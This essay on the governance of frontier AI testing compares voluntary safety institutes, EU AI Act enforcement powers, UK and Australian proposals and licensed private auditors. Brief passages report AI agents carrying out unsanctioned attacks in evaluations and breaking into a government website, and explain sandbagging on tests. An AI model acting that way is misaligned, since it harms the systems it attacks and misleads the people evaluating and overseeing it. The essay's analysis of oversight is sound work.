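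A second argument for a government institute is its access to secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator may need information that governments don't publish. For example, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier to help detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports encouraging early results on real conversations and a plan to share the approach with other developers through an industry body. This arrangement gives companies a tool that draws on secret knowledge while the knowledge itself stays in government.

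Governments may also want tests that models have never seen. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, developed with CAISI. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models, which typically answered about half correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's government relations, on why the data is "held out", or kept away from models so they can't learn from it. Scale has a commercial reason to recommend new tests, but leaked tests are a real problem.

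Both examples are better evidence for public involvement in testing than for denying the institute legal powers, because a regulator's staff can also hold security clearances and keep a private set of questions. DualChem also suggests that an institute can buy in some of its expertise, as long as its own staff can tell a good test from a bad one.

Supporters also argue that a scientific body can change its methods faster than a rule-maker can. For example, agents in AISI's own tests carried out unsanctioned attacks in July 2026, and by September 28 AISI had published a new evaluation of similar behaviour in simulations. An agency that had to consult on each change to an official test would probably have taken longer. But changing methods quickly makes results less cumulative. Legislators can also get some of this flexibility by leaving technical details out of the law, as the Tony Blair Institute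 recommends.

A better reason for the split may be that the science is immature. In 2024 AISI considered evaluation too young to certify any system as safe. A regulator often has to say yes or no. If it also ran the tests, it would be under pressure to treat a rough measurement as a firm one, while a separate evaluator can report that it doesn't know.

AISI has kept to an advisory role as models have become more dangerous. On October 12, 2026, it published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", which gives its view of the practices that developers most urgently need. AISI plans to develop those practices with industry and others.

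### Who sets the terms?

The main objection is that a voluntary institute works on the developer's terms. OpenAI decided what AISI could see, built the configurations, sorted the vulnerability reports and wrote the main public account of the work. AISI will want access to OpenAI's next model, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. A developer can also refuse access. AISI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had given nobody outside the US access to Mythos 5.1, although by October the institute was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

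Defenders reply that developers need credible outside testing. OpenAI credits its outside testers with finding problems it might have missed and with building trust in its products, and it hopes that more secure products will increase AI use. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger CAISI to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, as part of a single national regime. A company that would rather deal with CAISI than with different rules in each state has a good political reason to help CAISI succeed.

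An institute without legal powers can work only if the public believes it would report bad news. AISI reported some in its September evaluation, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. If AISI hid results like that, its favourable findings would soon be of little use to OpenAI or anyone else.

But a developer's interest in outside testing depends on what the test might find. OpenAI lost little by admitting to a flaw that it could fix in one business day. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release could cost a company months of sales, and under a voluntary agreement the institute cannot require the test that would lead to that finding.

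## The case for legal powers

A government with legal powers could require the test and act on the result. People who favour such powers don't usually doubt the skill of the voluntary institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective" but point out that it relies on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also warns, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

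All of these problems came up in 2026. Anthropic gave nobody outside the US access to Mythos 5.1. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, and the government called the disclosure of the incident inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). AISI could publish its unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra but couldn't make OpenAI act on them.

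### How the EU can demand a test

The EU already has a law that covers much of this. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

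A full case could go through five steps:

1. The AI Office sends the developer a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. The office can invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" before it asks for the model itself.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline.
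4. The office, or outside experts whom it appoints, tests the model.
5. If the Commission believes that the developer has broken the rules, it sends preliminary findings, considers the reply and may then impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The law also allows fines for failing to provide access (European Commission, *Article 92*), so a developer that refuses a test to avoid a bad result risks a fine.

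The Act barely defines access. It mentions APIs, the connections through which other software uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, gives the details. Under it, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it. It can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can use, and the developer must remove technical limits that would seriously impede the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, whereas AISI has to negotiate for a similar guarantee.

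Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains why the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wanted such deep access. Evaluators who can only send a model questions may miss "sandbagging", where the model deliberately does badly on a test. He cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging and that it had too little information about the model. This is a good argument for deeper access but a weaker one for requiring it by law, since OpenAI later gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol by agreement.

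The Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It would therefore have to connect an alarming evaluation score to a breach, such as a failure to address a risk of large-scale harm.

It's less clear how early in a model's life these powers apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But in the Future of Life Institute's online text of the Act, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that a model it uses only internally falls outside the law. Evaluators worried about what a model might do during training, or inside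 the company that built it, would want a clearer rule.

### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Commission published its draft on March 12, 2026 and took comments until April 9. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe that draft. The Commission adopted the final text, with several changes, on July 20.

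| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the Commission's access | The developer may have to "disable and remove" logging | The developer may have to disable logging |
| Speed of access | "Timely and effective" | Without undue delay, and by the deadline in the Commission's decision |
| Outside experts' contracts | The Commission considers contracts with the developer under evaluation over the previous 12 months | It considers contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months |
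| Choice of experts | An open selection procedure, with exceptions | An open call, which can create a standing list for later cases, with exceptions |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The final text keeps the core access powers. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had objected to employee-level access because it would mean something different at each company, and wanted the Commission to ask only for access "necessary and proportionate" to the evaluation. The final text still allows employee-level access but requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which partly meets the association's request.

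Uuk also got some of what he asked for. He had complained that outside experts didn't have to declare their interests, and the final rules require them to. He wanted the Commission to dismiss experts who lost their independence, and the rules allow it to. He also wanted an explicit right to test each model with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't mention versions without safeguards, although access to everything employees use would probably include them.

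The Commission didn't adopt his proposal to require it to publish a summary of each evaluation. This may be the most serious gap in the rules for reproducibility, because the Commission could obtain a model's weights, run an excellent test and tell other evaluators almost nothing about it.

The regulation lets a few outside technical experts hired by the developer check the Commission's evidence. Once the Commission has sent preliminary findings, they can normally read the case documents without redactions, except for internal Commission papers. They would have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. But they get no access if the Commission never sends preliminary findings, and they can't share what they read or use it outside the case, so other laboratories can't build on their checks.

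### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office first used its new powers on August 29, 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received it, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

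The Commission made these requests under Article 91. When Mondaq described them, a test under Article 92 was only a possible next step. The requests show that the Commission is willing to make legally binding demands, but not that it can obtain a company's weights or do anything useful with them.

The Commission is also under political pressure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Meanwhile, researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that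 the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. That sounds much like how AISI works, except that the AI Office can also impose fines.

### Proposals in Britain and Australia

The Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report identifies ten gaps in British law, among them the lack of any legal right to access models, to have someone independent verify safety claims, or to stop a deployment. It would keep AISI as a source of technical expertise and create a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a British association for technology lawyers, the regulator could:

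- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a model;
- suspend a service when nobody can control its risks.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee also wants these requirements to apply during development, which would address the uncertainty about how the EU's law applies to internal models.

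The committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the evidence for those decisions, and the regulator would enforce them.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had reached a similar view, though its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants a single independent oversight body, set up by law, that could write codes of practice and impose sanctions. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the body could also test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they question whether one regulator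 could know enough about industries as different as healthcare and legal services.

The committee also recommended putting AISI on a statutory basis. The British government had planned to do this, but by late November 2026 it had become more cautious. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government's response made no commitment to an AI bill, an oversight body or a statutory AISI.

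Australia's government has gone further. On November 10, 2026 it announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections, with a new regulator to enforce them and the Australian AI Safety Institute to provide technical expertise. Companies with the most advanced models would have to:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
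- report incidents quickly;
- publish a safety framework;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The government promises "significant penalties" but hasn't published a draft law. Piper Alderman notes that it still has to decide which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be and what an independent evaluation would involve. That last decision will determine whether the tests are useful. A law that required each company to hire an evaluator but set no rules on access or methods could produce many reports that nobody can compare.

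### One body to measure and another to compel

Most of these plans separate the people who test models from the people who give orders, though not all to the same degree.

| Law or proposal | Who would measure | Who would compel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and outside experts | The Commission, through the AI Office | In force |
| Commons committee | AISI and independent evaluators | A new regulator | Recommendation |
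| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A new oversight body, alongside a statutory AISI | The oversight body | Recommendation; no government commitment |
| Australian government | The AI Safety Institute and independent evaluators | A new regulator | Announced; no draft law |

The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI itself to become the regulator and license the developers of the most advanced models. This would avoid disputes between an evaluator and a separate regulator, and put the people who understand the tests in charge of enforcement. AISI would also have to judge whether its own evidence was strong enough to justify a penalty.

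Dividing the roles only partly addresses the fear that developers will confide less in an enforcer. If AISI passed everything from its weekly meetings with OpenAI to a regulator, OpenAI's lawyers would soon want to attend. But if AISI passed on nothing, the regulator might not learn about a dangerous model until after its release.

An Australian parliamentary committee wants to extend "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use information against a company that voluntarily disclosed it. The company would still have to fix the problem but would have less reason to hide it. The government's announcement didn't mention these protections, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. Such protections could also cover what developers tell a technical institute during a test, while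 the regulator could still demand the information by other means.

### Which companies can a country compel?

A national law has little force over a company that would rather leave the country than obey it. In December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. When the BBC asked Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds whether the law could require it, he replied that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, which come mainly from the US and China. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him as saying that countries were proposing regulation "when they've got no one to regulate".

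Reynolds may be right about Britain, but Britain's voluntary approach didn't secure Mythos 5.1 either. His warning also applies less to the EU, because it is a much larger market. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. But signing a code is easier than handing over weights, and the EU has yet to test whether it has the bargaining power to obtain those.

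Smaller countries could gain some of that power by acting together. A company might give up one market to avoid a test, but would be less willing to give up ten. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an agreement on AI safety. One aim of the agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is to let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. The Commons committee also supports an international convention, but doesn't want Britain to delay its own law while countries negotiate.

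Evaluators can test open-weight models without a court order, but even a regulator with strong powers can't recall all the copies after a bad result. For these models, legal powers would be most useful before release, but many of the developers are in China, beyond the reach of British or Australian law.

### Can the law keep up with the tests?

Paskov and colleagues' worry about rigid standards applies even more to statutes, because laws usually take longer to change than technical documents. The EU has avoided the worst of this problem by describing kinds of access and legal procedure in its regulation and leaving the choice of tests to the AI Office. If evaluators invent a better cyber range, the office can use it without new legislation. Australia's planned duty to respond to new standards would allow similar changes.

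The EU's regulation doesn't require the AI Office to run the same test on every developer's model, or to keep a test the same from one year to the next. Two companies could therefore both face lawful, competent evaluations and end up with results that nobody can compare. The office could prevent this by publishing a common protocol, but the regulation doesn't require it to do so.

Thresholds are harder to leave flexible, because a company that faces a fine or a ban is entitled to know what it did wrong. The Commons committee puts the lack of agreed thresholds first on its list of gaps. Thresholds will be difficult to write, partly because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI already use "hardened" to describe different targets. If a regulator could suspend a model for attacking hardened targets, the company's lawyers would dispute the word's meaning and might have a good case.

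### Finding people who can run the tests

The EU can now demand more access than AISI has ever had a right to, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That team has to cover risks from biological weapons to loss of control across many companies, and building a single cyber range can take months.

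The Commission replies that it doesn't have to do everything itself. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. It can also demand access to the developer's hosting computers, so it may not need the computing power to run the largest models itself. This should help, but a panel that meets from time to time can't replace a team that knows its own test environments and notices when one is broken.

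Good outside evaluators are also scarce, and many of them have worked with the companies they would have to test. Uuk compares the draft rules with those of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He doesn't think AI evaluation has enough experts for such a rule yet. He proposes letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028 if they give up their current ties, with stricter rules on past ties after that. He also wants a 12-month ban on going back to a developer, to keep experts from writing favourable reports in the hope of a job.

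The final regulation has no such ban and no transition period. It requires the Commission to consider an expert's recent contracts with any developer, but does not specify how much weight to give them. For example, the Commission would have to consider METR's agreement with OpenAI before appointing METR to test even a rival's model. If the Commission took a strict view, it could exclude some of the few teams with recent experience of testing the most advanced models.

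## The case for licensed private auditors

A government that can't hire enough testers could leave the testing to private organisations and concentrate on deciding which of them are good enough. Other industries have long relied on private inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers. That association became the first TÜV, and TÜV inspectors now check products ranging from cars to medical devices.

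Supporters of licensed private AI auditors call them independent verification organisations, or IVOs. They aren't bound by civil-service pay scales, so they can compete more easily with AI companies for staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors would mean the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill, capacity and speed. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that keep improving their methods, because it expects fixed rules to fall behind the science.

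Competition can also lower standards, because an auditor might win customers by overlooking problems that its rivals would report, rather than by finding problems that they miss. Who hires the auditors largely determines which kind does well.

### How a licence would work

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an IVO's finding should cover only the model version and use that the IVO examined, so a new version would need a new review.

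The most detailed plan for licensing IVOs is a bill in the US Congress, which some writers call the FRONTIER AI Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the process would go like this:

1. An organisation applies to the Commerce Department with a plan that lists its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date.
2. An under secretary licenses the applicant if it is independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan is adequate.
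3. Each of the largest developers hires a licensed IVO and gives it timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
4. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the department and the developer at the same time and recommends any changes. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, even if the developer uses it only internally.

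The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this division of labour because the bill keeps detailed technical standards out of the law. But it makes developers harder to compare, because each IVO would use its own tests, subject to minimum requirements from the department, and two developers could pass quite different ones.

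Under the bill, IVOs also do more than measure, because it defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs could therefore get the same scores on the same tests and still disagree, because one expected the model to do more good. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this by treating an IVO's findings as evidence and leaving the decision to regulators, courts and others.

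One clause would help with reproducibility by letting the department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the clause doesn't require a different IVO to do the work, and an auditor that repeats its own test may make the same mistake again.

Licensing would reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it would still need some. Someone in the Commerce Department would have to distinguish good plans from those that only look impressive, with advice from expert panels if the department formed them. The title of an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, sums up the worry that the bill neglects this need.

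### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from reading a company's documents to inspecting its data centres. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because a test of a public product can miss risks from poor security or from models the company uses only internally. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

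| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its written reasoning, and the option of switching off safety filters | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment | Possible already |
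| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, interviews with staff | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and major safety decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with large investment |
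| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor has to rely mostly on what the company tells it. It might report that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. METR seems to have had roughly AAL-1 access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

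At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own evaluations and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. This is the lowest level at which an outsider would regularly find out whether a company's results are reproducible. AAL-3 requires the kind of access to weights the European Commission can now demand. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody trusts the company at all, such as checking an agreement between the US and China.

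Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The bill's biggest category covers only developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Two $1 million audits a year would cost at most 0.06% of that spending over the same period. Finding enough skilled auditors looks much harder than paying them.

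The levels measure how far to trust an audit, not whether its results are comparable with another's. Brundage and colleagues want procedures to be reproducible where possible, but also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and change course when they find something unexpected. Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both useful experience and an interest in the idea's success.

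### Laws that license auditors and laws that require audits

A licensing law determines who can call themselves an approved auditor, while an audit law requires developers to hire one. None of the three state laws below does both, but the two federal proposals would.

| Law or proposal | Status | Does it license or approve auditors? | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
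| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Yes, through the Government Operations Agency | No | The risks of an AI system or model |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Yes, up to five IVOs in a pilot | No | The risks of AI systems, against standards set by the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | In law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | No | Yes, every year for large developers | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own safety framework |
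| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in a House committee | Yes, through the Commerce Department | Yes: a yearly audit for large developers, plus IVO assessments at least every six months for very large ones | The audit covers compliance with the developer's framework; the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, through CAISI | Yes, twice a year for large developers | Compliance with the law, and catastrophic risk |

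California's law imposes obligations on the state but not on developers. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write its application rules and its criteria for IVOs. The law sets no deadline for would-be IVOs to get their designation, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as that deadline. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry with standards for AI auditors' independence and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029.

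A voluntary scheme needs to offer companies something in return. Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped that presumption, and in the final law an audit that follows a recognised standard is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. In Connecticut, companies that volunteer and pass can also get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

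The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires AI developers to hire an auditor if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor needs relevant competence but no licence. Companies that break the law could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

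The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer kept the commitments in its safety framework, not whether those commitments were adequate. If the framework calls for a weak test and the developer runs it, the developer can pass. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model itself. The developer has to provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

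The FRONTIER Act would keep this kind of compliance audit and add a separate judgement by a licensed IVO on whether the safeguards are good enough. IVOs would assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

Like the Illinois law, the bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the department could raise but not lower. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power, the model could fall outside the bill's scope. The IVO requirement would begin only a year after the department licensed the first IVO with room for a client, so a shortage of auditors would delay it.

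The earlier Great American AI Act was a 269-page draft covering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that section 112 would put CAISI's director in charge of licensing. The draft would give CAISI a formal basis in law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. But CAISI also tests models, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a licensing body shouldn't carry out evaluations. An auditor might hesitate to contradict a CAISI result if CAISI could revoke the auditor's licence.

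The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry opposition to the draft bill's auditing rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later by two of the same members of Congress, is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### What the White House accord leaves open

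Meanwhile, the largest developers have promised to hire auditors without a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

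- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasted this light approach with a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release.

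The September text had no dates, so on December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on some. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

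A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. A six-month audit could therefore end after the developer has released three newer models.

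The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could each have an external auditor even if one hired specialists to attack its newest model and the other hired an accounting firm to review its paperwork.

### Why developers want to choose their own assessors

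The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes the case for letting developers decide when to bring in outsiders. It lists three jobs for an outside assessor:

- **Confirmation:** rerunning the developer's tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning.
- **Robustness:** testing the model with the assessor's own methods, or attacking its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** providing skills or staff that the developer lacks.

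A developer knows its own model best, so it can match the assessor to the risk. A model close to a biological danger threshold may need specialists and weeks of testing, while a quick review may be enough for a weaker one. The forum also wants assessors to get only the information they need, to protect training data and model weights. It adds that few organisations can do this work well, which is a fair reason not to make every developer hire an auditor at once.

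The forum sees value in repeating tests because assessors who rerun a developer's evaluation often find errors in how the developer ran it, or discover that small changes to a prompt alter the score. But full replication is expensive, and it may be impossible if a test uses secret techniques or equipment that the company can't share safely. Assessors therefore usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

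The argument for choice is strongest for supplementation, since a company that lacks a virologist has good reason to find a capable one. The argument is weakest for confirmation, because the company decides whether anyone checks its work. The forum thinks outsiders should recheck scores just below a danger threshold, but the company has much to lose from a second opinion on those scores.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. Such access could give auditors much better evidence, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator.

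### The credit rating problem

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. A strict agency risked losing the business. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

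The comparison is particularly bad for the licensing model because the rating agencies had both official designation from the US government and competitors. The designation didn't keep them honest, and competition let banks take their business to another agency.

AI auditors could be even more dependent on their customers. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that upset one of them could lose a large share of its income. Audit methods are also less settled than in finance, so an auditor can be lenient without lying. For example, only the harder format of SecureBio's virology test showed that OpenAI's o3 had improved on o1. A developer could prefer an auditor that used the easier format, and that auditor could still report its results truthfully.

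The new laws address only the most obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits forbid payment that depends on the result, and bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. California lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but also bans rewards for a favourable result. Under all these rules, an auditor still has an incentive to please the developer in the hope of a contract next year. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

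Supporters of licensing can reply that a lenient IVO would also risk losing its licence. It might keep one client for a year and then lose its whole business. This threat would help, but the government would first need to notice the bad audit. If it had licensed only two or three IVOs, it might also hesitate to close one.

The FRONTIER Act also weakens auditors' incentive to be careful. A licensed IVO, even a careless one, would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from its own wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might take the job, because one disaster could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower protection for auditors who follow established best practices.

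They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels they recommend for now, the developer could still pay.

### A fund that chooses and pays the auditor

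Kalkar and colleagues propose to take the choice away from developers but still make them pay. Their pooled fund would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay evaluation fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the work their systems will need.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits within the body that licenses IVOs but has separate governance, and neither companies nor IVOs have a say in running it.
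3. Licensed IVOs bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator, overseen by an independent committee, compares prices only among plans that are technically good enough. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work.
4. The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. It doesn't need to see the findings.

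The fund would also keep a protected reserve for replication, retesting and responses to incidents. It would release this money when there was documented evidence of a problem or risk, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the release. If a company disputed a finding, the reserve could pay for other IVOs to examine it.

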